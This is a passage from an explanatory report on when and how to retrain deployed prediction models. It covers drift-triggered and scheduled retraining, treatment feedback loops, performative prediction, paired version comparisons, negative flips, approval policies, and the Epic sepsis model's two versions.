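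Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real datasets, including flight delays and wildlife photographs, and two artificial ones. UPF had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, where CARA, an older cost-based method, did slightly better. The table shows average results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
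|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The drift alarm triggered the same number of retrainings whether retraining was expensive or cheap, because it doesn't factor in cost. UPF came close to the best schedule when retraining was expensive, but retrained less than half as often as it should have when retraining was cheap. For a purchased model, usually only the vendor can train the series of past models that UPF needs.

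### Fixed schedules and alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared simpler policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN, a statistical test, found a change in the error rate. The table shows percent accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

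| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one of network intrusions and one of loan defaults. The alarms did better only when the data kept switching between two states, and that advantage could be due to chance.

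The error threshold did badly because it used up its retraining budget too early. With short delays, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift, which is also the average of the three budgets, so none were left for after it. The threshold was 27%, not far above the normal error rate of 23.8%, so a higher one might have done much better. ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift.

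Dasari also found a harmless shift while choosing datasets. In a set of card transactions, 190 of 428 inputs had changed, but accuracy had not consistently fallen. ADWIN still used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

Delays can also reduce how often a model is retrained. When an update took 520 steps but the schedule called for one every 500, every second retraining had to be skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place. Similarly, a hospital that needs four months to test and approve a new version cannot retrain every quarter.

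When the model also learned from each new case as it arrived, none of the 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a difference large enough to matter, even when one policy was never to retrain. But Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that outcomes arrive immediately. Few deployers of purchased models have the access needed to update them after each case, and few get outcomes that quickly.

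Evidence from real patients favours monitoring over a fixed schedule. In *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model*, Davis, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. The US Department of Veterans Affairs could use the model to compare the quality of care in its 18 regions. The researchers applied three strategies to 90,295 procedures over the six years after the model's development.

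| Strategy | Updates | Observed ÷ expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | None | 0.75 |
| Retrain every year | 5 retrainings | 0.94 |
| Monitor, then choose the timing and type of update | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 |

The original model predicted too many injuries, which made most regions look better than they were. After either form of updating, the model showed 16 regions performing as expected and two doing increasingly badly.

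Monitoring may have succeeded here because it could lead to recalibration, while every alarm in Dasari's simulations led to full retraining. The data may also have contributed. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026), the yearly retraining used only the previous year's patients, while the monitoring strategy also used earlier ones. A sensible compromise is to review the model on fixed dates, make the smallest update that solves the problem, and keep an alarm for sudden failures. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with alarms but did not test the combination.

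### When treatment changes the outcomes

Davis and colleagues studied a model used to compare regions. Many other models prompt treatment that can prevent the predicted event. When the treatment works, the patient's record combines high-risk readings with a good outcome. A model trained on such records learns to associate those readings with low risk.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year have readings that indicate a 40% risk of kidney injury, and treatment cuts the risk to 10%. Staff treat everyone whose score is 20% or more and nobody else. The hospital retrains the model every year on the previous year's patients.

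| Year | Score for these patients | Treated? | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 400 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 |

The model works well in year 1, but retraining it on outcomes that its alerts had improved causes 300 extra injuries in year 2. Retraining also misranks patients. Those with a 15% risk never trigger an alert, so their score stays at 15%, and in year 2 they rank above patients whose untreated risk is 40%.

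Recalibration on the same outcomes would do similar damage. In year 1 the model predicts 400 injuries and 100 occur, so it seems to overestimate the risk fourfold. Recalibration would then lower the scores until the alerts stopped.

Keeping the old data helps for a while. In research on such feedback loops cited by *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. If the hospital in the example pools all its years, the score is 25% in year 2 and 20% in year 3, so the alerts continue, but they stop in year 4 when the score drops to 17.5%.

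*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to influenza vaccination. When high risk leads to widespread vaccination, the risk then looks low, and a naive reading of the new figures suggests that nobody needs the vaccine. Doctors' judgement can have the same effect without a model. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a doctor who gives extra fluids to a high-risk patient and so prevents the injury. The training data then link a dangerous medical history to a healthy outcome. The paper warns that testing the model on more data, from the same hospital or another, cannot detect this bias.

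The size of the effect depends on how often staff act and how well the treatment works. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated a range of both, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. After simulating the use of a model that predicts death, the researchers retrained it once and set its threshold so that it still detected 90% of deaths. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%.

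Other models in the same hospital can cause the problem too. The mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower when the researchers built it after simulating the use of a kidney-injury model. A vendor's model trained on a hospital's records may therefore be affected by another vendor's product. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every situation. These were simulations, and in practice hospitals seldom know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice.

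Successful treatment also distorts monitoring. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity (the share of events it detects) was about 40% too low, and its measured positive predictive value (the share of alerts followed by the event) was about 65% too low. An alarm can therefore go off because the model is working, and a hospital that trusts the alarm may retrain a good model on misleading outcomes.

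The bias can also go in the opposite direction, when a prediction is self-fulfilling. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a mortality model as a medical example. If staff do less for patients the model predicts will die, more of them will die, and retraining will strengthen the original prediction.

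### Does repeated retraining settle down?

The loan example comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that result when people use that model. Each retraining then chooses

θ_next = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

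A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the weights change. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance after five retrainings is at most about 3% of the original. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

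The kidney example violates the condition because it uses a threshold. Lowering a score from 20% to just below that withdraws treatment from 1,000 patients, so no value of ε is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between two values forever. The condition also requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

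Even a stable model can be a bad guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient with a risk of 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, where the amount of treatment is proportional to the score. If a score of 50% leads to full treatment, then

actual risk = 50% − 0.8 × score

Repeated retraining gives scores of 50%, 10%, 42%, 16% and 37%, which gradually settle at about 28%. That score is accurate, because patients who receive it do have a 28% risk. But they get only a little over half of the full treatment, which leaves their risk nearly three times as high as full treatment would.

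Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong. The outcome must keep a part that the model does not affect, s, and the training must penalise large predictions. If the model's influence is k times its score and the strength of the penalty is δ, then

next score = (s + k × score) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of k is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty always makes it converge. In the treatment example, s is 50% and k is −0.8, so the scores settle without a penalty. A penalty of δ = 0.5 would make them settle faster, but at 22%, even further below the untreated risk.

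Hardt also shows how to recover the untreated risk, s, from three successive versions of a model. With scores of 50%, 10% and 42%, the influence k is (42 − 10) / (10 − 50) = −0.8, and s is 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50%. The calculation works only if nothing else changes between versions, which an organisation cannot assume if it is retraining because its data are drifting.

### Obtaining outcomes that are safe to learn from

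The most direct remedy is to hold back the scores for a random group of patients and retrain on that group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Women in the holdout group would get the usual care without a score. The hospital has to choose the group beforehand rather than use patients who had a score but no treatment, since staff may have left those patients untreated because they seemed healthier.

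Patients in the holdout group face a higher risk of injury because their doctors get no alerts. In the kidney example, holding back alerts for 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients would lead to about 40 injuries among them instead of 10. That is 30 extra injuries, compared with 300 extra in a year when retraining has switched off the alerts. Data from 100 patients would give an estimate of the 40% risk that is accurate only to within about 10 percentage points, but that is precise enough to keep the alerts on.

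Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a holdout group, because the alternatives give everyone inaccurate scores. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean four times the total cost, but half the cost per patient. A holdout group is therefore easier to justify in a large health system than in a single hospital. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on a model and it has become standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk. A holdout group is therefore easiest to justify when a model is new or its benefit is still in doubt.

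A less drastic step is to record who received an alert and what staff did about it. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid, one of the researchers behind the intensive care simulations, urges health systems to track everyone affected by a model's predictions. This takes staff time or changes to the record system, but it doesn't withhold alerts from anyone. A deployer should start before the first retraining, since it may be impossible to work out later which patients staff treated because of the model.

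The records do not correct the bias by themselves. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model's inputs can make matters worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. To learn the true effect of treatment, it would need every factor that influences both the doctor's decision and the outcome, and few prediction models include them all.

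Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the effect of treatment separately and use it to correct the measured results. In the kidney example, treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and the model raised the share of high-risk patients treated from 0% to 100%, so it prevented injuries in 30% of them. Adding this to the observed 10% gives 40%, which shows that the original score was right and the model needs no retraining. In simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value stayed close to the true values.

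The correction does not withhold alerts from any patient, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment effect. Making that estimate takes statistical expertise and the assumption, which nobody can fully test, that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome. If the hospital in the example estimated the effect at 20 percentage points instead of 30, it would calculate an untreated risk of 30% and wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient, and assumes that the model influences staff only through its alerts. It corrects the overall performance figures but does not show which patients would have been injured without treatment, so a hospital that needs to retrain still lacks reliable outcomes to train on.

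## How is a changed model shown to be better than the old one?

Retraining can make a model worse, as it did when researchers re-estimated every coefficient of the lung transplant model each quarter. Someone therefore has to compare the new version with the old one before replacing it. The steps below usually come in this order, and each can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss.

| Step | What it adds |
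|---|---|
| Test on cases from after the training period | Shows whether the new version works on later data |
| Run both versions on the same cases | Shows whether the new version is better than the old one, and which cases it breaks |
| Split the results by subgroup and site | Reveals losses hidden by the average |
| Shadow running (the new version processes live data, but its outputs do not affect decisions) | Reveals faults in live feeds, slow responses and unexpected numbers of alerts |
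| Staged release to a few users | Shows how staff respond and what happens to their cases |
| Rollback to the old version | Reveals nothing new, but limits the harm from faults that the tests missed |

Developers can bring a test closer to real use by training the model on cases up to September 2025 and testing it on cases from October to December. A common mistake is to train on a random 80% of the year's cases and test on the rest. Both sets then come from the same scanners, policies and seasons, so the test cannot show how the model will do in 2026. If outcomes take eight weeks to arrive, the test should leave an eight-week gap between the training and test periods, because the live model will have the same gap.

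The test outcomes should also be free of the treatment effects described earlier. Otherwise, if the old version flagged a patient and staff then saved them, the flag will count as a false alarm.

### Comparing both versions on the same cases

Suppose a hospital runs both versions on 2,000 later cases. Each version uses its own threshold, chosen beforehand on other cases. The old version is right on 1,700 cases and the new one on 1,730, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

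| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,660 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 230 |

The new version repairs 70 cases and breaks 40. The other 1,890 cases do not help to show which version is better, because both got them right or both got them wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the 110 changed cases would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the result is from an even split:

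(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 = 8.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce 8.2 or more only about 0.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points, so the new version is very probably more accurate, but perhaps not by much. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same formula to compare how language models do on 164 programming problems under different prompts.

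Testing the two versions on separate sets of 2,000 cases would give a much less precise result. With the same accuracies, the interval would run from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.7, because one set might contain harder cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that testing on separate sets needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as testing both models on the same set.

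The formula becomes unreliable when few cases change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when fewer than 25 cases change.

McNemar's test also treats all errors alike. If the 70 errors the new version fixed were false alarms and the 40 it introduced are missed cases of sepsis, most hospitals would reject it. Testers should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately. The test uses only verdicts, so it cannot compare ranking or calibration. To compare those, testers can draw many random samples from the 2,000 cases, calculate the difference in AUROC or calibration slope between the two versions on each sample, and see how much it varies.

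Language models are harder to compare because the same version can give different answers to the same question. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which divides a change in score by its standard error and counts the change as real if the ratio exceeds 1.96. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 attempts and the new one in 3 of 10. A simple estimate of the standard error is 0.21, so the ratio is 0.3 / 0.21 = 1.4, and the drop could easily be due to chance. A single attempt with each version might have shown the new one to be worse, better or no different.

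### Checking subgroups and sites

An average gain can hide a loss at one site. The 70 repairs and 40 breaks might be distributed like this:

| | Cases | Repaired | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital | 1,600 | 66 | 20 | +2.9 points |
| Small clinic | 400 | 4 | 20 | −4.0 points |
| Both | 2,000 | 70 | 40 | +1.5 points |

If the versions were equally good at the clinic, a split as uneven as 4 to 20 would occur about 0.15% of the time. The hospital could install the new version and leave the old one running at the clinic, if the vendor allows it.

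Testers should choose a few subgroups in advance, because checking many produces false alarms, just as testing many inputs for shift does. In a small subgroup, a serious fault can go unnoticed. For example, if the new version makes no errors on 40 patients from a subgroup, its true error rate there could still be as high as 7%.

### What a few labelled cases can establish

Many deployers have far fewer than 2,000 cases with known outcomes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* traces the usual sample-size formula for a paired test to Connor (1987). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, the formula is

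n = [1.96 · √D + 0.84 · √(D − d²)]² / d²

where D is the share of cases that only one version gets right and d is the gain in accuracy. With D = 5.5% and d = 1.5%, as in the example, n is about 1,900. Detecting half that gain would take about four times as many cases.

With only 200 labelled cases, the hospital could expect about 7 repairs and 4 breaks. The confidence interval would run from a loss of about 1.7 points in accuracy to a gain of about 4.7, which would make a large loss unlikely but would not show that the new version is better. To have an 80% chance of showing a gain, the new version would need to be about 4.6 points more accurate than the old one.

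If a model gives yes-or-no verdicts, the hospital can avoid most of the labelling. It runs both versions on 2,000 cases without known outcomes and finds the 110 on which they disagree. One version must be right in each of these, so experts need to review only these cases, without knowing which version gave which verdict. This gives the same 70 repairs and 40 breaks, and the same value of 8.2, with about a twentieth of the labelling.

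The shortcut works only if experts can establish the true answer, as they often can for a scan but not for a future event. It also shows only the difference between the versions. It misses the 230 cases that both get wrong, so the hospital still needs a random sample to find out whether either version is good enough to use.

Even without outcomes, the hospital can measure how often the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 1% of cases, their accuracy across all the cases compared can differ by at most 1 percentage point. But if they disagree on 10%, the hospital needs outcomes to tell which version is better.

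### Negative flips

The 40 broken cases are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by all cases, which gives 2% here. Others divide it by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 2.4%, so published rates are not always comparable.

Some answers flip even when nothing important about the model has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image networks with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. If half of those were images that the first network got right and the second got wrong, switching to the second would introduce errors on about 5% of images without improving overall accuracy.

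These new errors matter because people learn when to trust a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She does not know this, so she may make wrong decisions about patients for whom the old version's advice was sound.

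In an online game that tested the idea, paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the system earned nothing. On average, a worker who accepted all the advice would earn nothing, while one who had learned exactly when the system failed, for instance on blue squares, would earn 3.2 cents per object.

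Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised the system's accuracy to 85%. The workers earned more if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than workers who received no update, because they had to learn its errors again. Their results later stabilised. The effect could be smaller in a hospital, because the errors in the game followed a simple visible rule and doctors probably have a vaguer idea of when a model fails.

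Bansal and colleagues also measured flips on real data, by training one model on 200 cases and its replacement on 5,000. When predicting deaths in hospital, one replacement raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77 but was right on only 40% of the cases the first model had got right. This update is extreme, because few vendors train their first model on only 200 cases.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) finds the same problem in language models. It covers updates within four families of small open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

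Customers who fine-tune a language model are affected too. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) retrained task adapters exactly the same way after an update to the underlying model and still found flips from right to wrong answers. They argue that changes from one wrong answer to another also matter, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

### Reducing the number of flips

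Developers can discourage flips during training. Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each difference between the old and new models' outputs, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right. When they retrained a small image network, the penalty cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate hardly changed (30.3% without the penalty, 30.5% with it). Giving extra weight to the cases the old model got right, without penalizing differences from its outputs, cut the flip rate only to 5.72%.

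Echterhoff and colleagues use a similar method for language models. They train a new adapter to match the updated model wherever the adapter already predicts the right next token, and the old model elsewhere. This reduced flips by up to 40%. But a strong penalty can limit improvement. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but that avoiding most of them reduced performance more. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off when an update adds new classes, because protecting the old classes can make it harder for the model to learn the new ones.

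Another approach is to keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify those cases, such as low confidence from the new model, but no signal worked best for every task and update. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. Only one example showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. They had also chosen the signals after seeing the results. Most of the signals require access to the model's internals, which customers of hosted models lack.

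A deployer that cannot influence training can still read through the 40 flips. If many of them involve elderly patients, it can warn staff before the release or have them review those patients.

### Effects on other systems

Other software may depend on a model's scores too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

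- System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C warns of deterioration on the ward, with tighter alert thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's output.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. Systems B and C may then receive scores outside the range their vendors tested, and C may do worse even though nobody has changed it.

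Suppose that scores of 10% and above are classed as high risk, and that System A used to overestimate risk. After the update, one patient's score falls from 12% to 8%, which is more accurate. But this also moves the patient into the low-risk class, so System C now requires a larger change in vital signs before it raises an alert. A paired test of System A would show an improvement but would not detect this change in System C's alerts.

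To find such problems, the hospital can replay recorded cases through the whole chain twice, once with each version of System A, and compare the final alerts and bed requests. If the updated version ranks patients in the same order as before, the hospital can restore the old classes by moving the boundary of the high-risk class to the equivalent new score. If the order has changed, the hospital has to test System C again.

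The hospital first needs to know which systems use the score. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, cites a survey in which fewer than half of 26 systemically important banks had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI. He recommends treating a language model like any other software component that can change, by recording what depends on it and running a paired test before each upgrade.

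### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

Tests on stored data can miss faults that occur only in live use. For example, a laboratory result may be in the stored record but have arrived an hour after the model needed it. Shadow running can reveal such faults because the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one. It also shows how many alerts staff would get. In the London breast screening study, two weeks of running the model without affecting care showed that the preset thresholds flagged too many women.

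Shadow running cannot show how staff will respond to the new version, because nobody sees its outputs. Staff may ignore its alerts, or trust it on cases where only the old version was reliable. A staged release tests how staff respond on a few wards first. Choosing those wards at random makes it easier to separate the effect of the update from other differences between wards.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If the new version fails badly on 1 case in 500, a trial with 300 cases has a 45% chance of including even one such failure. It takes about 1,500 cases to raise that chance to 95%. Someone also has to notice the failure, and staff need an easy way to report wrong outputs.

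If the new version does badly, a rollback restores the old one. The deployer should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as an alert rate outside a certain range or an error rate above the agreed limit. It also has to keep the old version's thresholds and input mappings, and the matching settings of systems such as C, because restoring the old weights alone could leave a combination that nobody has tested. The old version should keep running in the background during the staged release, which also allows the paired comparison to continue.

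A rollback also has drawbacks. The old version gets the 70 repaired cases wrong again, and staff who have adjusted to the new version's errors have to readjust. A rollback also cannot undo decisions that people have already made.

### How repeated updates can erode a model

Each update may pass its test while the model gradually gets worse. Many approval rules allow a new version to be slightly worse than the current one, because proving an improvement takes many cases and an update may have other benefits, such as lower cost. If the rule allows a loss of 1 point each time, the model can lose 10 points over ten updates. Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug has to be only about as good as the last one approved.

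An unacceptable version can also pass by chance. If each test has a 5% probability of passing an unacceptable version, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such versions will pass.

The US device regulator proposed letting manufacturers make certain updates under a plan approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) then simulated several approval rules. A new version was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and did not worsen the other by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated. In another, the proposed versions improved at first, then repeatedly got worse and recovered. The table shows the final sensitivity, and specificity was similar.

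| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors (BAC) | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| As BAC, but proven improvements allow more tests (BABR) | 0.777 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing updates only with the latest version led to about nine approvals and a 7-point loss. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the model lose much of its earlier improvement. The last two policies avoided both problems. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive periods by making each test stricter when there are many tests.

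This protection slows down good updates. When the simulated developer kept retraining on more data, BAC reached a final sensitivity of 0.952, almost the same as approving every update (0.958). But its average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825, compared with 0.922 for approving every update, because it took longer to approve improvements.

The guarantees also assume that patients and data sources stay the same. Feng, Emerson and Simon found that BAC still worked under drift if the ranking of the versions stayed the same. When the ranking kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while the first model would have reached 0.773. This is a serious limitation, since drift is often the reason for updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes the same gap and develops policies for data that shift.

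A deployer can apply the main idea without the full method by keeping the first version and the best later one, and running both on recent cases whenever it tests an update. Feng, Emerson and Simon also suggest a thorough review by experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Reusing the test data

Labelled cases are expensive, so developers may be tempted to test every update on the same ones. Each result then gives the developer some information about those cases. If the developer keeps the changes that score well, later versions can come to fit the peculiarities of the test cases, even without any intention to cheat.

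Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried to exploit the reuse of test data. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested them all on the same 100 cases, and pursued those that passed. With an ordinary test each time, at least one worse version was approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

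To remedy this, the tester tells the developer only whether each version passed, and requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The standard correction is very strict because it has to allow for every version the developer might have proposed after each possible series of passes and failures, which amounts to 32,767 versions for 15 tests.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues therefore reuse part of the error allowance after each approval and account for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, their best method approved an average of 5.5 updates and reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with two updates and 0.75 for the standard correction. This method requires the developer to describe in advance how they expect to update the model. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive care data, where the model predicted dangerous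 drops in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

A deployer can get some of this protection by keeping its test cases from the vendor and adding recent ones before each update. Withholding cases may make it harder to get errors fixed, however. If the hospital sends the vendor the 40 broken cases to correct, they can no longer serve as an independent test of the next version, and the hospital needs new ones.

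## Did local retraining repair a widely used hospital model?

Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the record-system company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, released in 2018, used the same weights at every hospital and did badly in independent tests. The second, released in 2022, lets each hospital train the model on its own patients. It ranks patients by risk better than the first, but Epic also made several other changes, and limited evidence on the second version without local training suggests that they may explain much of the gain.

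### The first version in use

Version 1 is a logistic regression. It adds up weighted inputs from each patient's record to produce a regularly updated score from 0 to 100. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays), according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

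The researchers set the threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The model then raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Doctors had already treated most of the patients with sepsis that it flagged. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

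According to Jercich, Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It said that their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed out that the model might have helped those 183 patients. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and its AUROC would have stayed the same.

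### What counted as sepsis

The two sides also disagreed about what the model should predict. Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think the company had made an error in its analysis.

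Timing matters because version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input. Its score can therefore rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, which gives the doctor no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They kept the model and the threshold of 6 fixed and changed only which scores they counted.

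| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The drop may be partly because less data is available early in a stay. Even so, an AUROC of 0.47 means the model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians began to act.

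Version 1 still performed poorly under a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Across 145,885 encounters in 2023, the median warning time was zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of cases.

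The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses, and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The three hospital factors tend to occur together, so data from nine hospitals are not enough to determine which matters most.

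### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before using it with patients, according to company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

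| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) |
| Outcome used in training | Sepsis according to billing codes, dated by the clinician's response | Sepsis-3 |
| Antibiotic orders | Used as an input | Less influence on the score |
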